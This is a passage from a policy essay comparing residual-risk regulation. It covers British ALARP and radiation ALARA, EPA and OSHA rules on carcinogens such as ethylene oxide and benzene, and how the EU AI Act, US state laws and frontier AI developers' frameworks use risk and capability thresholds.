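The other figures are no more certain. If the true frequency of explosions is 1 in 3,000 years, the benefit rises to £135,000 and the cost is only about 1.5 times as large. HSE also thinks the judgement should reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, which strengthens the case for the building. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis only as part of an argument. According to Fingleton, nuclear operators rarely calculate the costs, and most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative.

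### Good practice usually decides

Most employers never do such a calculation, because other companies and regulators have already worked out what to do about most hazards. HSE uses "relevant good practice" to mean an established precaution that it accepts as satisfying the duty. It estimates that it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what an operator does with such practice. An employer who follows relevant good practice doesn't have to estimate the risk and cost separately, because whoever established the practice has already considered them. The legal duty still applies, so an employer with an unusual hazard may have to do more.

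Good practice adds a technology standard to the duty. For everyday hazards, operators meet the duty by using proven measures, and they need explicit weighing only for new or complicated risks. The standard rises when new technology makes stricter measures reasonably practicable. HSE warns that a precaution may not be good enough even if everybody in an industry uses it. In this respect its approach is more demanding than an American standard for existing factories, which is based on what the best of them already achieve.

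But good practice can become a list of requirements that nobody has weighed against the risk. Fingleton gives the example of Hitachi-GE, which submitted a reactor design already in use abroad. Some ONR inspectors objected to the height at which a crane would lift used fuel, citing a 30 cm limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different type of reactor. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

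For the same reactor, the company added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by about a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 mSv, the most exposed neighbour's yearly risk fell by about 1 in 200 million. These examples show how a company can spend large sums on tiny risks because arguing with the regulator seems harder than building what the regulator appears to want. The taskforce chose the examples, and they don't show how often this happens.

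ONR has since published a policy on how its inspectors should use good practice. The policy emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). Nuclear operators must also use the best available techniques (BAT) to protect the environment, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* makes them responsible for balancing that requirement with ALARP.

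### Using the calculation to remove a safeguard

Operators have sometimes used the test to justify removing an existing precaution, which safety specialists call "reverse ALARP". For example, a plant might have a backup cooling pump that costs £30,000 a year to maintain and prevents expected harm worth £10,000 a year. The operator could argue for scrapping the pump because maintaining it costs three times the value of the harm it prevents.

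This argument leaves out the bias towards safety. If the right factor for this risk is ten, the operator must keep the pump until it costs more than ten times the harm it prevents, or £100,000 a year. Comparing the saving directly with the harm uses a factor of one instead. If the pump is also established good practice, a favourable calculation does not release the operator from the duty. HSE holds that the law rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option".

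An incremental calculation is also easy to repeat. The operator could use the same argument to justify removing the alarm next year and the night-shift technician the year after, each time treating the weakened plant as the new starting point. Each step may look small, especially if the estimates ignore how the remaining safeguards depend on each other.

HSE does let operators change or relax controls when circumstances change, provided the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. For example, the pump may no longer serve any purpose if the plant has replaced its dangerous chemical with a harmless one. Here the hazard has shrunk, whereas in the first case only the operator's willingness to pay for safety has fallen.

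### Radiation protection works in a similar way

International radiation protection combines a dose limit with a duty to keep reducing doses below it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, has three principles. A practice that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm, nobody's dose may exceed the limit, and doses below the limit must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. The third principle is called optimisation. ONR treats ALARA and ALARP as broadly equivalent, though the Commission refers only to proportion, not gross disproportion.

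The argument for ALARA depends largely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose carries some risk. If some dose were harmless, a regulator could set the limit there and require nothing more. Under the model, any limit above zero leaves a risk that someone might be able to reduce cheaply, so planners also use a "dose constraint", a ceiling on the dose from a single source, set below the legal limit. The recommended constraint for the public is at most 0.3 mSv a year, so that several sources together are less likely to exceed 1 mSv.

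The model is uncertain at low doses because the extra cancers it predicts are too few to detect among other cancers. Critics think there may be a dose below which there is no harm, but the Commission and the British government still consider the model the best available tool for protection.

### What US agencies have done to ALARA

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The Department of Energy, which regulates radiation at its own sites, acted before the NRC. Breakthrough Journal's *The Public Confidence Game* notes press reports in January 2026 that the department was abandoning ALARA. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the department had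 stopped using the principle by July.

The NRC published its own proposal on 15 July 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency kept the linear model because the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is definitely safe. It still proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that would make precautions such as training and dose monitoring mandatory when expected doses exceed certain percentages of the limit.

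The NRC gave reasons that would apply to almost any open-ended duty. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) summarises them as uncertainty about how much reduction is enough, subjective enforcement, and spending that brought no meaningful safety benefit. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule requiring motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because many American states do require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that prudent.

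In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey thinks ALARA was a fair idea that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable. In the same article, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, fears that without the rule companies will lose their incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, likewise warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses.

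The main American limits would remain at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, though some workers could exceed theirs in special circumstances. By the NRC's own model, at the British conversion rate, 50 mSv implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 400, two and a half times the level HSE considers unacceptable for workers. American reactor workers receive far less on average, but they work under a system that includes ALARA, so their present doses do not show that the limit would be enough on its own. The NRC can fairly object to spending money on trivial doses, but that objection would justify setting a level below which nobody has to do more, like the British safety objective, rather than removing the duty all the way up to the limit.

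Comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. Existing operators would not have to change their programmes, and Nieh expects the rule to mainly affect new, smaller reactors.

### Should "gross" go?

Fingleton's taskforce wants Britain to keep ALARP but weaken it. In the taskforce's November 2025 report, Fingleton argues that operators and regulators have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". His main example is the public safety objective of 0.02 mSv, which is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 mSv an average person in Britain receives each year from all sources, and a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight (about 0.08 mSv). Defenders answer that inspectors use the objective only to decide when to stop seeking further improvements. Fingleton replies that everyone treats it as a target, because ONR says it reflects modern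 standards.

The comparison with natural radiation shows that the dose is small, but that alone does not settle whether a company may impose it, because nobody chose natural radiation and no company profits from it. A better argument for changing the objective is the cost of meeting it, which consumers and taxpayers eventually pay.

The taskforce recommended three changes:

- *Government should define tolerable risk for nuclear power.* Regulators would then presume that a risk in the broadly acceptable region is already low enough, unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise.
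- *Regulators should revise their numerical targets* and bring them into line with international levels.
- *"Proportionate" should replace "grossly disproportionate".* The law would list what to consider, including the hazard, the likely harm, the cost, and whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

Fingleton also points out that courts have applied the test inconsistently, and that Lord Mance called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute in a 2011 Supreme Court case. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, points out that a change would have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry, since the 1974 Act covers employers generally.

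In the control-room example, "proportionate" could remove the duty to strengthen the building, because a factor of five is hard to call proportionate even if it might not be grossly disproportionate. The workers would also lose the margin that now protects them against errors in the company's own estimates, and the company would gain most from those errors. The last item on the taskforce's list adds to this concern, since almost any company can describe its own business as desirable.

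The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle but was more cautious about the details. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, promised an expert panel to clarify, by June, how the nuclear industry should use HSE's three regions. It ruled out changing the dose limits, the linear model or the regions. The government also undertook to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, rather than abolish the test, after a consultation by summer 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) reproduces a ministerial statement that limits the clarification to nuclear work. That would avoid disrupting other industries, but the same words in the same Act could then have different meanings in a nuclear power station and a chemical plant.

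The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo, and some of the promised risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September 2026. ONR had opened a consultation on its revised assessment principles on 27 July, and *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) says the final version is expected in December. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still planned to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027.

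The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* goes much further and calls for scrapping ALARP altogether. It blames ALARP for the cost of the Hinkley Point C power station, which needed about 7,000 design changes. But the government's own response also blames the 22 years between the completion of Sizewell B and the start of building at Hinkley, during which most of the skilled workforce retired or left, so the high cost doesn't show how much ALARP contributed. Determined operators can also sometimes win less demanding requirements under the existing test. Fingleton reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one project by arguing successfully for less earthquake protection.

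ONR cites its 2024 survey, in which 72% of stakeholders considered the regulator proportionate. The survey had 150 responses, so it provides modest evidence about ONR's reputation and little evidence about whether particular safety measures were worth their cost.

The hardest question is who should decide what is tolerable. Fingleton argues that elected ministers should, because the judgement depends on what society values. Only they can take into account effects such as the harm to health from burning more gas if safety work delays a reactor. But the same ministers are promoting nuclear power and want it built quickly. The government also plans to let ONR consider growth, climate and national security. Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, expect that risks which would now stop a licence application may become acceptable. For instance,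 if regulators raised the public objective from 0.02 mSv to the international constraint of 0.3 mSv, the yearly risk at which they stop pressing for further reductions would rise from 1 in a million to 15 in a million. That may still be a sensible level, but residents near a proposed reactor could reasonably ask ministers to defend it on safety grounds, separately from the wish to build faster.

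## What happens when a technology standard is followed by a risk test?

American law on toxic air pollution starts with a technology standard, and EPA later checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. British safety law starts instead with a limit on risk and adds a duty to reduce it further. Congress chose the American order in 1990, after a standard based on health alone had produced very little in twenty years. The old and new standards were both in section 112 of the Clean Air Act and covered the same kind of pollution, so their results can be compared fairly directly.

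### Seven pollutants in twenty years

From 1970, section 112 required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set emission standards that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". It did not mention cost. Once EPA had listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose a standard. By 1990 the agency had listed eight: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides, inorganic arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had regulated all of them except coke oven emissions. Its rules covered only some of the sources, according to a Senate report quoted in Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026).

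Carcinogens were the main difficulty. For a poison such as mercury, officials can look for a dose that harms nobody and set the standard well below it. For most carcinogens, regulators assumed, as they do for radiation, that every dose adds some risk, so only zero emissions would be safe. Taken literally, the law would have closed refineries, steelworks and much of the chemical industry. EPA was unwilling to do that, but it also had no clear authority to declare some number of cancers acceptable. Since listing a pollutant started the 180-day clock, EPA could most easily avoid the choice by not listing it.

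EPA did act on vinyl chloride, the gas from which manufacturers make PVC plastic. In 1974 a company in Louisville, Kentucky, reported a rare liver cancer among its PVC workers. Although the law mentioned only health, EPA set a technology standard in 1976. It required the lowest emissions that the best available controls could reach, because a limit of zero would have shut down the industry. Environmentalists sued, and in 1977 EPA proposed stricter limits with zero as the eventual goal. It withdrew the proposal in 1985 because it judged that the further reductions would cost too much for what they achieved.

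### Safe first, cost second

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the withdrawal. It argued that if EPA could not identify a safe level, the law required zero emissions. EPA argued that it could base the standard on cost and technology. In *NRDC v. EPA* (1987), the full federal appeals court in Washington rejected both positions.

Judge Robert Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. EPA therefore had to decide what level of emissions was safe, based on health alone. It then had to add a margin for what scientists did not know, and here it could consider cost and feasibility. EPA could use cost to decide how far below the safe level to set the standard, but never to justify setting it above that level.

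The court left EPA to define "safe" in numbers, and the agency did so in a 1989 rule on benzene, a carcinogen that escapes from chemical plants and fuel tanks. EPA looks at the added lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, assuming that person breathes the highest estimated concentration for 70 years. This risk should normally not exceed about 1 in 10,000. When it adds the safety margin, EPA then tries to lower the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

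*Comments of the Attorneys General* (State Attorneys General, 2026) notes that the higher figure, 1 in 10,000, is "presumptive", so it works like a flexible limit. EPA may accept a slightly higher risk or reject a lower one after considering how many people the pollutant reaches, what other illnesses it causes and how good the estimates are. The lower figure, 1 in a million, is a goal. Spread over 70 years, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million a year. That is close to the Dutch limit for neighbours of hazardous sites and about seventy times stricter than the British upper limit for the public.

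An invented plant shows how the two steps work:

| Option | Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 300 in a million | none |
| Better seals | 90 in a million | $4 million |
| Seals and an incinerator | 15 in a million | $6 million |
| Total enclosure | 0.8 in a million | $90 million |

EPA would have to rule out the first option even if $4 million a year would bankrupt the plant. It could then compare the other three on cost. It would probably choose the incinerator, which cuts the risk by another five-sixths for $2 million, and reject the enclosure, which costs $84 million more. NRDC's reading would have required something even stricter than the enclosure.

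In *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (1996), George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper examined whether the ruling changed EPA's decisions or only how the agency explained them. They used its past decisions on pesticides, asbestos and hazardous air pollutants to infer statistically how much cost it would accept to prevent one case of cancer. Before 1987, EPA's decisions on air pollutants depended on costs and cancer cases much as they would have under a law that required balancing the two, and the implied value was roughly $15 million per case. After the ruling, EPA first reduced the risk to the most exposed people to an acceptable level regardless of cost and weighed costs only for further reductions, so it accepted a higher cost per case.

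The sample of air pollution decisions was small, and a statistical pattern can't show what officials were thinking, but the result fits what happened with vinyl chloride. EPA had considered cost even though the law left it out, and that omission kept the agency from discussing cost openly. The court's two steps allowed EPA to consider cost, but not when deciding how much protection to give the people at highest risk.

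### Congress puts technology first

The 1987 ruling corrected the reasoning behind the health standard, but EPA still had to assess the risk of every pollutant before it could regulate. In 1990 Congress removed that requirement by listing 189 pollutants itself. It told EPA to set technology standards by 2000 for all industries that emit them in large amounts, based on what the best performers achieve. Within eight years of setting those standards, EPA has to consider the residual risk and set stricter ones if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. Congress kept the old wording and the benzene rule's method for this test.

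Under the new text, EPA "shall promulgate standards" if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still 1 in a million or more. In 2008, in another case called *NRDC v. EPA*, the Washington appeals court held that these standards need not bring the risk below that level. EPA had reviewed plants that make synthetic organic chemicals, found risks above 1 in a million, and kept the existing standards because further cuts would cost too much. The court reasoned that Congress had only required EPA to issue standards, which it had done by readopting its old rule word for word. The 1 in a million figure therefore triggers a decision but does not determine the result, and only the much looser benchmark of 1 in 10,000 resembles a limit.

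The redesign succeeded in getting rules written. EPA finished its first round of technology standards in 2004, four years late. The standards covered 174 categories of industry, and EPA expected them to cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year. The agency reports that total US emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017, but that figure includes reductions from cleaner cars and fuels, and some of the fall would have happened anyway. Tons are also a crude measure of harm, because one ton of a potent carcinogen can do more harm than a thousand tons of a mild irritant.

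EPA has reviewed the risk that remains after technology standards in dozens of industries and usually found it acceptable. Up to 2020, the exceptions included primary and secondary lead smelters, ferroalloy plants and a group of miscellaneous organic chemical producers. This record is only limited evidence that the best performers' technology usually protects health well enough, because each review depends on what EPA believes about emissions and toxicity at the time. Commercial sterilizers passed their review in 2006, and EPA later concluded that some of them were among the most dangerous sources it regulates. EPA also assesses each industry separately, although people may live near plants of several kinds.

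### How a safe industry became a dangerous one

Ethylene oxide gas sterilizes about half of American medical devices, including many that heat or moisture would ruin. It also causes leukemia and other cancers in people who breathe it for years, according to AP's *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical used to sterilize medical* (2026).

EPA set technology standards for sterilizers in 1994, generally requiring larger plants to remove 99% of the ethylene oxide gas from their main vents. In the late 1990s, several plants had explosions when concentrated gas from one type of vent reached the burners meant to destroy it, and in 2001 EPA dropped the standard for those vents. The rule also did not cover gas that leaked from storage areas and from newly sterilized products. In 2006 the agency reviewed the risk, found that the standards protected the public with an ample margin of safety,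 and left them unchanged.

Ten years later EPA finished a new assessment of the gas, based largely on a study of more than 17,000 sterilizer workers. The State Attorneys General explain that it raised the estimated cancer risk thirtyfold for adult exposure and sixtyfold for exposure from birth. A person who breathed 1 microgram per cubic metre for a lifetime would now have an added risk of 5 in 1,000. The concentration that corresponds to the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 is therefore:

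0.0001 ÷ 0.005 per microgram = 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre

Under the old estimate, the benchmark was about 1.2 micrograms. In 2018, Michigan officials calculated that the air in residential areas near a sterilizer in Grand Rapids could contain as much as 0.3 micrograms, which was well below the old benchmark but fifteen times the new one.

A plant could create such risks lawfully. The Sterigenics sterilizer in Willowbrook, Illinois, had a permit that allowed it to emit about 18 tons a year and did not require it to control leaks or the vents that EPA had exempted. In 2019 EPA estimated that, at emissions of only about 2 tons a year, some 11,500 people would have a lifetime cancer risk of at least 1 in 10,000, and about 60 of them a risk of around 1 in 1,000. Sterigenics closed the plant after monitors found high levels nearby.

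EPA's inspector general urged the agency in 2021 to review the industry again. EPA did, and found that the emissions its rules allowed could put the most exposed person at a risk of 8,000 in a million, eighty times the benchmark. According to Earthjustice, EPA expected its April 2024 rule to cut emissions by about 90%, reduce the number of people whose risk exceeded the benchmark from 85,000 to none, and reduce excess cancers from eight a year to one every five years.

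In its 2024 rule, EPA extended technology standards to leaks and vents that had none, and added stricter risk-based standards for plants that use a lot of gas. The largest plants, for example, had to remove 99.99% of the gas from their sterilization chambers. EPA also required most plants to measure their emissions continuously.

### May EPA test the risk twice?

In March 2026, EPA proposed to withdraw the risk-based standards. *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) argues that EPA never had the power to issue them, because section 112 allows only one risk review per industry and EPA had already done that review in 2006.

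EPA infers mainly from the statute's text that Congress wanted only one risk review. Congress told EPA to repeat its technology reviews at least every eight years, but it set a single deadline for the risk review and did not mention repeating it. EPA also argues that an unlimited power to reopen risk decisions would deprive companies of certainty, and that it had never used such a power before 2024. It says new evidence about a pollutant can still count, because in a technology review it may accept a higher cost per ton for a very dangerous substance.

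In comments filed by Earthjustice, eleven environmental and health groups read the same text as requiring EPA to repeat the risk review. The deadline runs from the "promulgation of standards", and they argue that it restarts whenever EPA revises its technology standards, because each revision issues new ones. An early Senate bill had tied the review to the "initial promulgation" of standards, but the Act omits the word "initial". The groups also point to pollutants that EPA adds to the list, such as the solvent 1-bromopropane, added in 2022. If each industry gets only one risk review, EPA could never apply the risk test to that solvent in industries it has already reviewed, however dangerous the solvent turned out to be.

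Sixteen attorneys general and California's air regulator take a narrower position, under which EPA must review the risk once and may do so again. This seems the easiest reading to defend. A legal duty to do something once does not usually forbid doing it twice, and the contrast EPA relies on can simply mean that Congress required repeated technology reviews and left repeated risk reviews optional. The outcome is still hard to predict, because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it and, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

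EPA's history also weakens its case. In 2006, commenters asked it to allow for changes that might raise the risk later, such as new homes beside a plant. EPA declined, saying it could revisit any rule given enough evidence. It now says this remark referred to technology reviews. But the 2006 decision is much harder to defend if the agency cannot later correct its judgement of an industry's risk.

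Relying on technology reviews alone would also change how EPA treats cost. The 1987 ruling kept cost out of the decision about what is safe, whereas EPA considers cost throughout a technology review. Once an industry had passed its only risk review, EPA could leave people at a risk far above 1 in 10,000 because reducing it was too expensive. Vargas (2026), in *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*, notes that the new interpretation would apply to every pollutant under section 112, even if new toxicity data emerged.

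EPA also cites doubts about its own 2016 toxicity estimate as a separate reason for repeal. It says that using a different statistical model and a central estimate, instead of a cautious upper one, could together make the figure up to five times lower. A fivefold reduction would lower a sterilizer's estimated risk from 300 in a million to 60, which is below the benchmark, but it would lower the worst case only from 8,000 to 1,600, still sixteen times the benchmark. Texas regulators have derived a far lower estimate, which the chemical industry prefers. EPA rejected that estimate in an earlier rule, and in 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld EPA's use of the 2016 figure.

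EPA also mentions newer studies that could change its estimate, but does not say whether they would raise or lower it. One of them followed more than 7,000 women who had worked in sterilizing plants. The State Attorneys General report that the most exposed women died of breast cancer at three times the rate of unexposed workers, which does not suggest that the gas is safer than EPA thought. Earthjustice adds that Congress required an ample margin of safety because estimates of cancer risk are always uncertain.

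### What the repeal would change

The plants would still have to meet technology standards, some of them strict. At the largest existing plants, the requirement for the rooms where sterilized products release leftover gas would drop from 99.9% removal to 99.6%, which would allow four times as much gas to escape. Half of the plants already reach 99.9%, according to EPA data. The proposal would also relax the technology standard for new vents from such rooms, make continuous measurement optional, and end the national requirement to enclose the areas where gas leaks.

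EPA estimates that the changes together would increase ethylene oxide emissions by 7.8 tons a year compared with the 2024 rule. Chemical Processing's *EPA Proposes Changes to Ethylene Oxide Sterilizer Emissions Rule* reports that companies are expected to save about $43 million a year. That is about $5.5 million per additional ton. EPA did not quantify the health effects, so the saving per additional case of cancer can't be calculated from its analysis.

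EPA defends the proposal partly on medical grounds, saying that the Food and Drug Administration and others had warned that sterilizers might be unable to comply, which could interrupt the supply of medical devices. A shortage of sterile catheters could also kill people, and a risk test that considers only cancer among a plant's neighbours would miss those deaths. Under the two-step method, however, this is a reason to give plants more time or to find other ways of sterilizing, not to call a risk of 8,000 in a million safe. Illinois's experience suggests that deep cuts are possible, at least at some plants. After the state passed its own law in 2019, a Medline sterilizer installed controls that reduced its permitted emissions from 10,780 pounds a year to 150, and in 2025 it emitted 116.

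Comments closed on 15 May 2026, and EPA had published no final rule by early October. HealthDay's *New EPA Rule Could Loosen Limits on Medical Device Sterilization Gas Emissions* (2026) reported in March that the agency would probably issue one within a year. The 2024 rule remains law, but in July 2025 President Trump exempted about 40 of the 89 sterilizers, giving each two years beyond the original deadlines of April 2026 and April 2027. Environmental groups have sued over the exemptions. Earlier lawsuits against the 2024 rule, brought by both industry and environmentalists, are on hold.

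In its final rule for smaller chemical plants, announced on 31 March 2026, EPA also dropped ethylene oxide controls it had proposed earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Rule Targets 15 Air Toxics, Drops Ethylene Oxide Limits* (2026). The court's eventual ruling will matter for other industries too, because in May 2024 EPA used a second risk review to tighten standards for synthetic organic chemical and polymer plants.

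### In workplaces the risk test comes first

The Clean Air Act protects people outside an industrial site, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the limits inside it. Since 1980, OSHA has had to work in the opposite order, applying the risk test first and the technology standard second.

In 1978 OSHA reduced the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Much as EPA had with vinyl chloride, it reasoned that because nobody knew a safe level for a carcinogen, the limit should be the lowest that industry could feasibly meet. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that before OSHA may require whatever is feasible, it must show that the existing exposure poses a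 "significant risk" which a new standard would reduce.

Stevens illustrated the range of risk with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call that significant. He required OSHA to produce evidence, but he did not expect it to calculate the risk exactly, and he allowed it to use cautious assumptions.

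OSHA then estimated that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 part per million would cause about 10. In 1987 it adopted the 1 part per million limit that the Court had struck down seven years earlier. The test made OSHA show that the rule was worth having, but workers meanwhile spent years under a limit ten times looser. The demand for evidence still slows the agency. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop a standard.

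Testing the risk first prevents an agency from making an industry spend money on a trivial danger. But in workplace law no risk test follows the technology standard, so feasibility alone determines how much risk remains. OSHA's benzene limit leaves a risk of about 10 in 1,000. That is ten times the level Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant, and a hundred times EPA's benchmark for people living near a plant.

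Both laws apply to sterilizers that use ethylene oxide. OSHA's main limit for the gas, 1 part per million, dates from 1984, long before EPA's new toxicity assessment. In a document cited by Earthjustice, EPA estimates that, without new protections, as many as 1 in 17 sterilizer workers could develop cancer from the gas over a career. The workplace safety law sets no deadline for OSHA to review its limit.

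## Which forms do AI laws and AI developers use now?

None of the main laws on advanced AI specifies how much residual risk is acceptable, whereas EPA's benchmark does so for cancer near a chemical plant. The AI laws mostly require developers to choose, publish and follow their own criteria. Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds, and a company whose model crosses one usually has to add safeguards rather than stop.

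### Laws that ask the developer to choose

The EU's AI Act refers to residual risk most directly in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to reduce risk until the remainder, from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". This works like a limit, because a provider may not sell a system that fails the test. But the Act does not set an acceptable level or say who decides, which will normally be the provider.

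The same paragraph contains a technology standard. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". The Commission originally proposed "as far as possible", a phrase that had caused years of dispute over medical devices, and critics wanted the law to let providers weigh costs against benefits. The final wording exempts providers from measures that are not technically feasible, but does not expressly exempt them from a measure because it is expensive.

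Another paragraph may let providers take cost into account, because it confines the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using principles such as ALARP, which would give providers a point at which they could stop reducing risk. Read literally, the word "reasonably" also excludes from the article any danger that nobody can reasonably mitigate, so the provider would not even have to judge whether that danger is acceptable.

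Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might decide that the tool may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. The Act requires a number but lets the provider choose it. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

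Frontier models fall under a separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can show compliance. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, and to using those criteria to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that companies must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what models can do.

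The code also requires a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the margin has to cover the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests fail to bring out its full ability, or that users get around the safeguards. For example, a company that believes a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 60% of the steps in a laboratory test might set its boundary at 45%. The code leaves both numbers to the company.

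The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) combines these self-written criteria with a technology standard. Signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk. They may use something less advanced only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. That will be hard to show for most frontier models, so the technology standard may be stricter in practice than the acceptance criteria.

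Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but may do so by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. It is still unclear how lax a criterion the Commission would tolerate.

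At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. This is quite a strict limit in form, but each company sets its own thresholds and the promise has no legal force.

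California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. A frontier model would have to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, and the risk must be "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

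A broken promise can therefore be unlawful in California, which gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious ones. For example, Anthropic (2026) addresses the new state laws in a Frontier Compliance Framework, while its better-known safety policy remains voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The limit was stated in words, much like the one in the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the courts would eventually have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely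 follows California's approach.

### Capability thresholds are usually triggers

Most capability thresholds for AI trigger precautions but do not cap risk. They work like a building code that requires sprinklers in every building above a certain height but lets a builder who installs them build higher.

Meta's framework is the main exception. Ziosi and colleagues contrast developers that use thresholds as tripwires, leading to outcomes such as "do not release", with developers that use them as ladders, where each step brings stricter safeguards. They put Meta in the first group, and Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework in the second. Even so, Meta's 2025 framework bars the company from publishing a model in its "high" risk category only until mitigations have reduced the risk to "moderate".

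Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels". Under version 3.0 of its framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to September 2025, the company tightens security when a model reaches one of these levels. It must also argue, before a general release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains something rarer, a numerical limit on what gets through the safeguards. A deployed model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on subjects such as biological weapons. This limit applies after the company has added its safeguards, as a criterion for residual risk should. But it counts answers instead of harm, and one complete answer about a dangerous virus could matter more than a hundred vague ones.

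Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as the attackers, and so do not connect a safeguard to a particular accident or attack. In their view, this makes it hard for a company to justify any given safeguard. They also find that companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires.

Most frameworks also don't explain how to add up a model's biological, cyber and sabotage risks. EPA tried to judge the total risk from methylene chloride, before a court stopped it. Adding up risks is harder for AI because the harms are so different. Ziosi and colleagues see no agreed way to combine a risk of mass death with, say, an erosion of privacy, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

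### OpenAI's "Critical" model

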